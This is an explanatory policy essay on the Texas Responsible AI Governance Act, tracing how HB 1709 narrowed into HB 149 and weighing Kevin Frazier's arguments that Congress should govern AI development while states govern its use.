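# Kevin Frazier on the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and State AI Regulation

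## Kevin Frazier and the two versions of the Texas bill

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses of artificial intelligence and limits some uses of it by state and local government. It began as a much broader bill on "high-risk" AI. The differences between the two versions make the act a useful case study in whether Congress or the states should write the rules for AI, a question they have not settled. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, thinks Congress should govern how companies develop AI models and states should govern how people use those models within state borders.

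Frazier runs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the university's law school, teaches courses on AI and connects students with start-ups in Austin. His faculty page, Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*, describes him as the school's first AI fellow. He is also a senior editor at Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, and co-hosts Scaling Laws, a podcast on AI policy. Before coming to Texas, he worked at Google and Cloudflare, clerked for the chief justice of the Montana Supreme Court, taught at St. Thomas University College of Law and held a research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI. He has testified before Congress three times, most relevantly here on 18 September 2025, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

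He is also a senior fellow at the Civitas Institute, part of the University of Texas at Austin, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, and an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, according to the Civitas profile *Kevin Frazier*. He has written essays for Civitas since at least July 2025, the month after Texas enacted TRAIGA. The profile describes his research as focused on reforming bureaucracies and updating regulations to make room for innovation. He approaches state AI laws from that perspective, which doesn't determine whether his argument is right.

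Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. In the AI debate the higher government is usually Congress, but TRAIGA also preempts any city or county rule on the use of AI. A moratorium is a temporary federal ban on passing or enforcing certain state AI laws. Supporters of either measure usually cite the "patchwork", meaning the differing state laws on the same subject that a company operating nationally must obey.

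A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use. If a software firm sells a résumé-screening tool to a hospital chain, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The first Texas bill gave developers and deployers different duties, while the enacted law mostly treats them alike.

### HB 1709

State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties before the 2025 session. According to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, the draft incorporated recommendations the caucus had gathered through a request for information, including that regulation should cover only high-risk systems that could affect individual rights. Capriglione filed the bill as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024.

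Its text, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), depends on two definitions. A "consequential decision" is one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to something important, or on its cost or terms. The bill lists thirteen such things, including employment, housing, insurance, financial services, health care, schooling, utilities, parole and voting. A "high-risk" system is any AI system that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision.

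An AI system counted as a substantial factor only if the decision-maker considered its output, the output was likely to alter the result, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Because of the third condition, a lender that gave an AI score 40 per cent of the weight and the applicant's income 45 per cent would have fallen outside the bill. Small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, would also have fallen outside it. The definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, yet employment was on the list of consequential decisions, so it was unclear how far the bill protected job applicants.

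Developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the bill defined as unlawful discrimination that results from deploying an AI system. Before handing over a system, the developer had to give the deployer a written High-Risk Report covering proper and improper uses, known limitations, performance measures, the type of training data and the steps taken to keep unlawful bias out of that data. A developer with reason to believe that its system broke the rules had to correct the system immediately, withdrawing or recalling it if necessary.

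Deployers owed the same reasonable care and had most of the recurring paperwork. They had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days after any intentional and substantial modification of the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its input data and outputs, its known limitations, and the monitoring after launch. Deployers had to keep these records for at least three years after last deploying the system. They also had to notify the authorities and the affected consumers if they discovered that the system had discriminated against someone. A deployer that put its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modified one, also took on the developer's duties.

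Consumers also had the right to be told, before or during the interaction, that they were dealing with an AI system, what decision it might make about them and which factors it would use. If the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they could appeal it and get an explanation.

HB 1709 also banned some uses of AI, and several of the bans depended on what a system did or could do, regardless of its developer's intent. One covered manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Another covered any system "capable of producing" unlawful child sexual imagery or deepfakes, which might include a general-purpose image model however careful its developer had been. The bill also prohibited social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics), identifying individuals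 from biometric data and images scraped from the internet, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion.

The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and had to give 30 days' notice before suing. A company that fixed the violation in that time and documented the fix avoided the suit. Fines ran from $80,000 to $200,000 for a banned use or a violation that could not be fixed, and from $50,000 to $100,000 for other violations that were not fixed. Continuing to operate in breach carried a fine of up to $40,000 a day.

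### HB 149

The enacted law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), has a wider scope than HB 1709 but imposes fewer obligations. It has no high-risk category, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and does not exempt small businesses. It drops the High-Risk Report, the annual impact assessment, the risk policy and the consumer's right of appeal.

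The remaining rules for private companies are mainly bans, and each depends on intent. No one may develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. No one may do so with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, or with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. The ban on systems for making child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes also requires sole intent. A separate clause prohibits intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that engages in sexual conversation while imitating a child. Sole intent is a demanding standard, because a company that also had an ordinary commercial purpose can argue that the ban does not apply.

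The discrimination clause adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. A disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. Suppose the hospital chain's screening tool rejects applicants over 50 at twice the rate of younger ones. Under HB 1709, the question would have been whether that risk was foreseeable and what the companies had done about it. Under HB 149, the attorney general can use the disparity as evidence but also needs other evidence of intent, such as internal messages showing that the chain wanted a younger staff. Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, contrasts this with New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which does not require proof of discriminatory intent. HB 149 also exempts insurers already subject to insurance discrimination rules, and treats federally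 insured banks as compliant if they obey banking law.

Government bodies have more obligations. An agency that offers the public an AI system must disclose that the system is AI, even where this would be obvious, and health-care providers must make a similar disclosure to patients. The ban on social scoring applied to everyone in HB 1709 but now applies only to government. Governmental entities also may not develop or deploy AI to identify specific people from biometric data or scraped images without consent, if gathering the material would infringe a legal right.

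Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The attorney general must set up a website for consumer complaints and, after receiving one there, may issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information made before any lawsuit. The items it can cover closely match the contents of the old impact assessment: the system's purpose and deployment context, inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring after launch. Texas in effect replaced a yearly duty to write this information down with a duty to produce it on demand after a complaint. The list omits the old assessment's specific analysis of discrimination risk, although a catch-all item for other relevant documents might cover it.

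A company then has 60 days to cure the violation, twice the period in HB 1709. The penalty for a curable violation left uncured fell to between $10,000 and $12,000, while the range for uncurable violations stayed at $80,000 to $200,000. The act also protects a defendant if someone else misused its system or if the defendant found the violation through its own testing. One clause presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but the chapter no longer imposes a general duty of reasonable care, so the clause seems to be left over from the earlier bill.

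HB 149 kept two institutions from HB 1709 in altered form. The first is a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies test products under supervision with some legal rules suspended. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs it. Participants may test a system for up to 36 months without the usual licences but must file quarterly reports. The department cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans. The second is a seven-member advisory council. The governor appoints three members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. HB 149 forbids the council to issue anything binding, whereas HB 1709 would have let it adopt standards for ethical AI development.

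| | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems for most duties, all systems for the bans | All AI systems |
| Duties on private companies | Reasonable care, reports, yearly impact assessments, consumer notices | Very few beyond the bans, apart from disclosure in health care |
| Test for discrimination | Known or reasonably foreseeable risk | Intent |
| Time to cure | 30 days | 60 days |
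| Fine, curable violation | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Fine, uncurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Sandbox | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |
| Council | Ten members, with power to adopt rules | Seven members, advisory only |

### How the bill narrowed

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, the same day the House referred HB 1709 to its Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency. That referral is the last action that BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records for HB 1709. The narrowing happened in stages. As first filed, *H.B. No. 149* had already dropped "high-risk" from its scope clause, but it still defined "sensitive personal attribute", a term that does not appear in the final law. Smaller cuts came late. On 20 May the Senate's version of the clause on sexual chatbots covered a system "capable of" such conversation,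 according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), but the enacted clause covers only a system that "engages in" it.

The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 on 23 May. The House accepted the Senate's amendments a week later by 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June, noting that Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

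The reasons the bill shrank are less well documented than the changes themselves, but the clearest evidence is of pressure from business. The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), a business-backed group that lobbies on litigation law, sent detailed objections to the first draft, which would have let individuals sue. Every business group that responded asked Capriglione to remove that provision, and he did so before filing HB 1709. TCJL still complained that the filed bill otherwise closely tracked the draft, and that the new right of appeal could make the law's application harder to predict. HB 149 then removed the right of appeal and nearly everything else that made HB 1709 expensive to comply with. This sequence is consistent with business opposition having shrunk the bill, but doesn't prove it.

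The sponsor's statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's analysis of HB 149 justifies the bill by citing testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". HB 1709 addressed inadvertent harm through its assessments and its duty of care. HB 149's bans that require intent do not cover such harm, and the analysis does not explain the change of approach.

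### Enforcement and the 2026 election

Chambers reported that, as of 21 May 2026, the attorney general had brought no action under TRAIGA and the Department of Information Resources had not publicised a standard way to apply for the sandbox. Around August the department's director, Tony Sauerhoff, told its board that appointments to the advisory council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The act requires the department to consult the council in creating the sandbox, so the pending appointments may account for part of the delay. The six agencies in that headline are using a different sandbox, which a separate law created for public bodies. The act's timetable also partly explains the lack of enforcement. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to launch the complaints website, and TRAIGA's investigative demands depend on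 complaints made there.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general throughout this period, pursued AI companies under other laws. In September 2024, before Capriglione had filed either bill, Paxton settled with Pieces Technology, which had advertised very low error rates for the AI products it supplied to Texas hospitals. On 23 October 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging breaches of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the alleged harms include ChatGPT encouraging vulnerable people into suicide. TRAIGA has a ban on that subject, but to use it the state would have to show that OpenAI intended the result. Paxton also asked the court to make OpenAI obtain approval from a court-appointed evaluator before it releases new models, a heavier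 restraint on a developer than anything in either Texas bill.

Paxton ran for the US Senate in 2026, and on 3 November voters elected Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, to succeed him as attorney general. Johnson is the first Democrat to win the office since 1994. He has promised to concentrate on work such as consumer protection and anti-corruption, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General's Office for Democrats* (2026). He and the other 30 members of the Texas Senate all voted for TRAIGA on 23 May 2025.

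Once Johnson takes office in January 2027, only he will be able to sue under the act, so his priorities will largely determine whether it has any practical effect. His campaign promises suggest more enforcement, and Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that Texas lawyers are already weighing new strategies on that assumption. But he will have to prove intent, as Paxton would have, and like Paxton he may find consumer protection law easier to use. He also stands to inherit the OpenAI case.

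The election also affects the advisory council. Klibanoff and Mahajan (2026), in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*, reported that Republicans lost every statewide race, including those for governor and lieutenant governor. Those two offices appoint five of the council's seven members. Unless the outgoing officials fill the seats first, Democrats will choose most of the body that advises the legislature on whether to change the law.

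## Frazier's criticism of the Texas bills and of differing state laws

Kevin Frazier has written much more about state AI laws in general than about TRAIGA. He made his few direct comments on the act after Governor Abbott signed HB 149. They concern how Texas will enforce the act and how it fits with federal policy, and none of them condemns it.

In *Welcome to the AITX Community AI Policy Update*, a newsletter for AI developers, Frazier urged Texas start-ups in late August 2025 to press for "predictable and clear enforcement" of the act and to send legislators detailed, practical feedback before the rules were settled. He cited Colorado as a warning. Its legislature passed a wide-reaching law on automated decisions in 2024, and Frazier called the law's broad definition, vague standards and ambitious timetable "red flags". Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations, expecting the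 interested parties to clarify it later, but they made no meaningful progress in the 2025 session. Frazier did not say that TRAIGA had the same defects.

Frazier was more openly worried about other parts of the Texas government. The Texas Workforce Commission was about to ban local workforce boards from using AI meeting assistants, and he thought this inflexible policy might signal a wider reluctance to adopt AI. He also told readers to watch Ken Paxton's investigation of AI mental health tools, because its outcome might show how the attorney general would treat AI companies that appear to skirt the law.

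On 20 December 2025, Frazier commented on TRAIGA to KXAN, an Austin television station. The University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* gives only a paraphrase of the comment, under the headline of a story about youth camps. According to the paraphrase, Frazier explained that a recent executive order explicitly treats government use of AI, which TRAIGA regulates, as the proper domain of states.

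The harshest attacks on HB 1709 came from critics other than Frazier. In January, Fortune (2025) quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who called the bill "exactly the kind of state-level overreach the United States should avoid". Omaar argued that federal and state antidiscrimination laws already apply to AI, so the bill would add a third layer of rules. Other critics warned that it would in effect bind developers outside Texas and might outlaw models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

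### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump had signed the order nine days before Frazier's KXAN comment. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It gives the commerce secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state laws. States with laws on that list would lose eligibility for some federal broadband money. Federal agencies must also consider making other discretionary grants conditional on a state having no such law or agreeing not to enforce it.

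The exception Frazier mentioned is in section 8, where Trump asked two advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law overriding state AI laws. The draft could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or a state government's own procurement and use of AI. The order's sections on lawsuits, the evaluation and funding contain no similar exception. Frazier was therefore right that the legislation Trump requested would leave government use of AI to the states, but in the meantime the exception does not protect TRAIGA's rules for Texas agencies from a lawsuit or a funding penalty.

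Those rules are still an unlikely target, because making a state agency disclose its chatbot costs AI companies almost nothing. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the employment firm Littler, concluded that HB 149 places most of its compliance burden on government bodies and very little on private business.

The provisions for companies are more exposed, although less so than Colorado's law, the only one the order singles out. Trump objected that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. In Texas, a disparate impact alone does not prove discrimination, so companies have less reason to alter a model's outputs. The Texas attorney general's investigative demands could be more open to challenge, because the order also targets laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose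 information in violation of the First Amendment.

Texas was due up to $3.3 billion from the broadband programme, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The order's penalty covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, so Texas risked losing less than the full amount.

Texas lawmakers had begun defending the act before Trump signed the order. In November 2025, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, led a letter to Ted Cruz and John Cornyn, who represent Texas in the US Senate. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats signed it, making up just over half of the state senate. They asked Cruz and Cornyn to support the Texas law and oppose any federal attempt to restrict state AI rules. They wrote that a moratorium would make Texas's work on child pornography, data privacy,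 discrimination and the accountability of large technology companies "moot". Cornyn had previously expressed concern about federal preemption. Cruz stood next to Trump at the signing and argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold the United States back in its race with China.

Carol Alvarado, who chairs the Democrats in the Texas Senate, objected that only Congress can preempt state law. The order relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request for legislation, and does not itself declare any state law void. The White House published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

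### A thousand bills

Frazier made his general case against differing state laws in *1,000 AI Bills*, a May 2025 Lawfare essay written with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The essay (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) does not mention Texas, although the Texas House had passed HB 149 about two weeks earlier. Applying its argument to the Texas bills is therefore an inference.

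Frazier and Thierer begin by noting that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, and that the vast majority were state bills. This total includes bills they approve of, such as those to study how government bodies use AI or to promote its use. They say most state bills would regulate AI in advance, often based on hypothetical concerns, but they don't say how many would.

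They consider two types particularly harmful. One restricts frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as California's SB 1047 would have done if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it. The other is meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it happens, as Colorado's law is. HB 1709 was clearly of the second type. HB 149 fits neither type well, because it has no special rules for frontier models and bans only intentional discrimination.

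Most bills never become law, so the number of bills is a poor measure of the regulation companies face. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. In Texas, for example, Capriglione filed two bills for the 2025 session. Only one passed, and it dropped most of the duties in the other. But a single law in a state as large as Texas or California can affect a company more than hundreds of failed bills, so the low pass rate does not refute the patchwork argument.

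States also coordinate, and Frazier and Thierer themselves describe a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform AI discrimination law. They cite it to show how far a bad model law could spread. But if the group succeeded, companies would face much the same rule everywhere, and the only remaining objection would be to the rule itself.

The same thing happened with frontier models. Frazier and Thierer warned that AI companies would need different auditors in different states if a handful of states passed versions of New York's RAISE Act, which was then a bill requiring annual third-party inspections. New York adopted a frontier AI law in December 2025, but it mirrors the one California enacted in September, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

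Texas is better evidence for Frazier and Thierer on this point. Its lawmakers studied Colorado's law carefully, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), and HB 1709 used many of the same concepts. But the legislature then chose a test of intent, so a hiring tool that unintentionally disadvantages older applicants could break Colorado's 2024 law while complying with TRAIGA. A company operating in both states would have to design for the stricter rule or run two versions of its product.

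### Vague terms

Frazier and Thierer object to "open-ended" terms in state bills, such as "consequential decisions", "substantial factors", "reasonable care" and "high-risk" applications. They add that bills define developers, deployers and distributors in conflicting ways. A vague term causes a company more trouble when many states use it, because each state's courts and attorney general may interpret it differently and the company has to guess at every interpretation.

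HB 1709 used all of these terms. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to HB 1709, noted that the bill also placed obligations on distributors and defined "high-risk" more broadly than its model, the European Union's AI Act. HB 149 dropped most of these terms.

| Term | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Triggers most of the duties | Gone |
| Consequential decision | Covers thirteen areas, such as jobs and housing | Gone |
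| Substantial factor | Decides whether a system is high-risk | Gone |
| Reasonable care | A duty on developers and deployers | Remains only in a presumption that helps defendants |
| Developer and deployer | Separate duties for each | Kept, with mostly the same rules for both |
| Distributor | Has its own duties | No separate category |

The criticism is more justified for some of these terms than for others. A lender with a scoring formula could check whether the AI score outweighed every other factor, the test in HB 1709's definition of a substantial factor. But a hiring manager who reads an AI score, a CV and a reference before deciding has no percentages to compare, so her employer could not be sure whether the bill applied.

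Courts have developed the "reasonable care" standard over many years of negligence cases, but Frazier and Thierer argue that its meaning in model development is far from settled and that trial courts should not have to work it out. Their argument is stronger for developers than for deployers, because a company training a new kind of model has few comparable cases to follow. A hospital chain that buys a screening tool can at least look to how courts treat other careless employers.

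HB 149 has uncertainties of its own. As of May 2026, the attorney general had brought no case under it, so no court had ruled in an enforcement case on what "intentionally aims" or "sole intent" requires. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* notes that the attorney general can also demand "high-level" information about an AI system. Companies and the state may disagree about how much detail that means. Ferraro and Saber (2025) predicted in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law would probably subject many private businesses to regulatory review.

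Much of the uncertainty therefore now concerns the attorney general's choices rather than the statute's definitions. Frazier's August 2025 advice to start-ups is especially relevant because they can easily read a short list of bans but cannot tell from it how often the state will demand records. Frazier does not seem to oppose enforcement by attorneys general in general. In January 2026 he called for a dedicated AI hotline to help them protect consumers without impeding innovation, according to the University of Texas School of Law. The complaints website that TRAIGA requires serves a similar purpose.

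### Costs for small firms

Frazier and Thierer also argue that differing state laws hurt small companies most. An impact assessment takes roughly the same work whether a firm has twenty employees or twenty thousand, and the larger firm can spread the cost over far more sales. Each additional state with its own form of assessment adds to the smaller firm's disadvantage. They think differing laws would especially hurt open-source developers, who usually have few resources for legal work.

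Their evidence is mostly testimony. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite burdensome", and a venture capital firm warned that a patchwork of state rules would "cripple Little Tech". Both have a financial interest in lighter regulation. Polis is more persuasive because he warned that the patchwork would "tamper innovation and deter competition" while signing one of the laws that would help create it.

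Frazier and Thierer do not give a measured compliance cost for any state law. The Texas Tribune reported that HB 149 would cost $25 million and add 20 full-time staff, 12 of them in the attorney general's office, but those are the state's costs of running the law, not a company's costs of complying with it. Without a compliance figure, it's hard to know whether the burden would be a nuisance for a start-up or a reason to stay out of a market.

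The argument also applies less well to HB 1709 than the complaint about vague terms does, because the bill exempted small businesses. They might still have been affected indirectly. A large hospital chain, for example, would have had to assess a screening tool it bought from a start-up, and would probably have asked the start-up for the necessary information. Medium-sized firms just above the threshold would have had all the duties without a large company's legal department. HB 149 has no small-business exemption, but the law firm Moore & Van Allen describes the bill's burdens on the private sector as "minimal".

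### Acting early or waiting for Congress

Frazier and Thierer also object to how early the states are acting. They say bills like Colorado's would treat some new AI products as guilty until proven innocent by requiring companies to meet cumbersome mandates before bringing the products to market.

The innovation lost to such rules is hard to measure because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to build. It is easier to see whether legislators can correct an early law. Colorado's legislators failed to clarify their law in the regular 2025 session but returned to it in a special session that August, before the law took effect. Once the Texas advisory council has members, it could recommend changes to TRAIGA.

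Waiting also has drawbacks, some of which Frazier and Thierer acknowledge. They write that AI has in many cases "amplified and accelerated" harms that existing law addresses, and mention a young user's suicide and the spread of deepfakes. They respond that consumer protection and other general laws already provide remedies. Ken Paxton's settlement with Pieces Technologies and his lawsuit against OpenAI lend this some support, because both relied on laws that were not written for AI. However, a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, while HB 1709's assessments were meant to find problems beforehand. The disagreement is largely about whether that kind of prevention justifies the paperwork and product delays.

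State lawmakers are acting for the simpler reason that Congress has not. Angela Paxton told the Texas Tribune that "it's hard for Congress to do stuff" and that states should not be "locked down" in the meantime. In a signing message from the Texas Office of the Governor, Abbott said he signed HB 149 because of uncertainty about future federal law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based nonprofit, pointed out that Republicans and Democrats in Texas had agreed on a law while Washington was deadlocked.

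Frazier and Thierer think waiting for Congress is worth the delay. They argue that the framers of the Constitution wanted Congress to lead on interstate commerce even if that postponed substantive action, and that state laws passed while Congress studies the subject may have irreversible consequences. Their argument is more convincing where existing law can address harms in the meantime. It is therefore stronger for discrimination claims, where federal and state statutes already apply, than for cases where a chatbot encourages self-harm, where the courts are still working out who is liable.

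Frazier and Thierer support some state action on AI. They praise Utah, whose Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy offers "regulatory mitigation", in which a company deploying AI works with the state to develop safeguards for a specific use. They also praise "Right to Compute" measures in Montana and New Hampshire, which would protect the public's access to computing resources. Montana's became law on 21 April 2025. That July, Frazier discussed Utah's approach on *Scaling Laws*, the podcast he co-hosts, with Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah office, and Cass Madison, who works with state officials on AI policy (Frazier, Madison and Boyd, 2025).

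Utah's example also supports the usual defence of state experiments, that other states can copy what works. TRAIGA's sandbox is similar to Utah's arrangement because a company works under state supervision in return for some relief from the rules. The sandbox should count in HB 149's favour by the reasoning in *1,000 AI Bills*, but other states can learn little from it until companies have used it.

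## The constitutional argument against state rules on AI development

Frazier set out his constitutional argument against state AI laws before a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025. If it is right, some of those laws are already invalid, and a court could strike them down without waiting for Congress. Vague terms and compliance costs, by contrast, are reasons for Congress to override state laws. His testimony criticises laws in California, Colorado and New York but does not mention the Texas act, so any application to Texas is an inference.

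### From three principles to a dividing line

In the written version, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), Frazier attributes three principles to the framers of the Constitution. Combined with a factual claim about how companies train AI, they form an argument:

1. Only the federal government may handle matters that affect the country's economic and political stability.
2. A state's authority ends at its border, however large its population or economy.
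3. Government depends on consent, so people should not live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for.
4. A company trains one frontier model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training regulates it for everyone.
5. Therefore the development of frontier models is a federal matter, and states may govern how people use those models within their borders.

The first principle supports the conclusion without the fourth step. Frazier gives the example of bioweapons, which AI has made easier to build, and he thinks state laws should not delay a national defence against them. The second and third principles do need the fourth step, because a rule on training violates them only if it changes the model that people in other states receive.

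Rules on use usually have no such effect. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), published by Lawfare five days after the hearing, Frazier gives the example of a school district deciding when its teachers may use AI. In his testimony, he also leaves states free to police deceptive practices, set standards for the AI they buy and require disclosures in particular contexts.

Frazier had introduced the historical part of the argument that June, in the National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025). Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, states undercut each other's trade policies. When Massachusetts retaliated against Britain, Connecticut declared its own ports free. The framers responded by giving Congress power over interstate commerce. This history applies better to a state that favours its own firms than to one that regulates every AI laboratory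 alike. California's rules fall heavily on Californian companies, which can lobby the legislature and whose employees in the state can vote legislators out.

The line between development and use was not new either. Frazier's testimony cites "Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development", a January 2025 article by Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In November 2025 Frazier discussed the same division of authority with the firm's chief legal and policy officer in a16z's *Who Regulates AI*. The firm has a financial interest in where the line falls, but some people without one also favor the distinction. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, opposed broad preemption at the September hearing, but he thought states should lead particularly on "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI", according to the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's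 *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

The third principle is the hardest to confine to AI. Frazier acknowledges that California's emissions rules also affect drivers who cannot vote there. He argues that AI is different because losing access to the best models would matter more than an inconvenience. That may be a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't show that people outside a state consent any less to its AI laws than to its emissions rules. He also asked Congress to let residents of other states sue over AI laws with effects beyond a state's borders, which suggests he thinks their current remedies are inadequate.

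### The dormant Commerce Clause and the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long read that grant as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars states from discriminating against out-of-state commerce. Texas, for example, may not tax Californian software more heavily than its own. Under a second test, called Pike balancing, a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

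Some litigants argued for a third rule, under which a state law would almost automatically be invalid if its practical effect was to control conduct outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected this rule, which Frazier's second principle closely resembles, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in May 2023.

The case concerned Proposition 12, a Californian ban on selling pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. Most of the affected farms were outside California. Pork producers argued that the law regulated other states' farms and that its costs outweighed its benefits to Californians. The Court affirmed the dismissal of their case in what the Environmental Law Reporter's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) calls a "splintered" decision. The justices divided differently on each question:

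| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are laws that control conduct in other states almost automatically invalid? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh a law's moral benefits against its economic costs? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
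| Should the case end there? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

A company challenging a state AI law can therefore still argue discrimination or an excessive burden. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh conclude that lower courts should follow the four justices who found no substantial burden and held that the clause does not protect a firm's preferred way of operating. But six justices preserved Pike balancing, and a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* relies on it to argue that some state AI proposals burden the rest of the country far more than they benefit the state.

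Other parts of the Constitution might limit a state's reach. Justice Kavanaugh named three, according to the Federalist Society: the Import-Export Clause, which restricts state duties on imports and exports; the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which limits discrimination against citizens of other states; and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which makes states respect each other's laws and judgments. Frazier cited the same three, alongside the dormant Commerce Clause, in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review in August 2025. He acknowledged that scholars and courts disagree about where the ban on extraterritorial laws comes from, but argued that courts could still enforce it. That position is hard to defend after *Ross*. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Constitution may have no "Territoriality Clause".

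### Separate pigs and a single model

Frazier responds to *Ross* by arguing that AI models differ from pigs in a way that matters legally. A farmer can raise some pigs in larger pens for California and the rest as before, but a laboratory cannot adapt part of its output for one state in this way, because it trains a leading model in one process that takes months and costs millions or billions of dollars. At the hearing he called training a second frontier model to suit one state "a billion dollar undertaking".

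In a February 2026 Law360 article, *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, he and Adam Thierer compare training an AI model to baking, where swapping sugar for salt changes the whole batch. A small change made for one state could alter the answers that users everywhere receive, whereas changing a pig pen in California does not affect pigs in Iowa.

The factual claim is sound for rules that govern training. If New York required laboratories to leave certain data out of training, a company would probably apply the rule to its only frontier model, and Texans would use that model.

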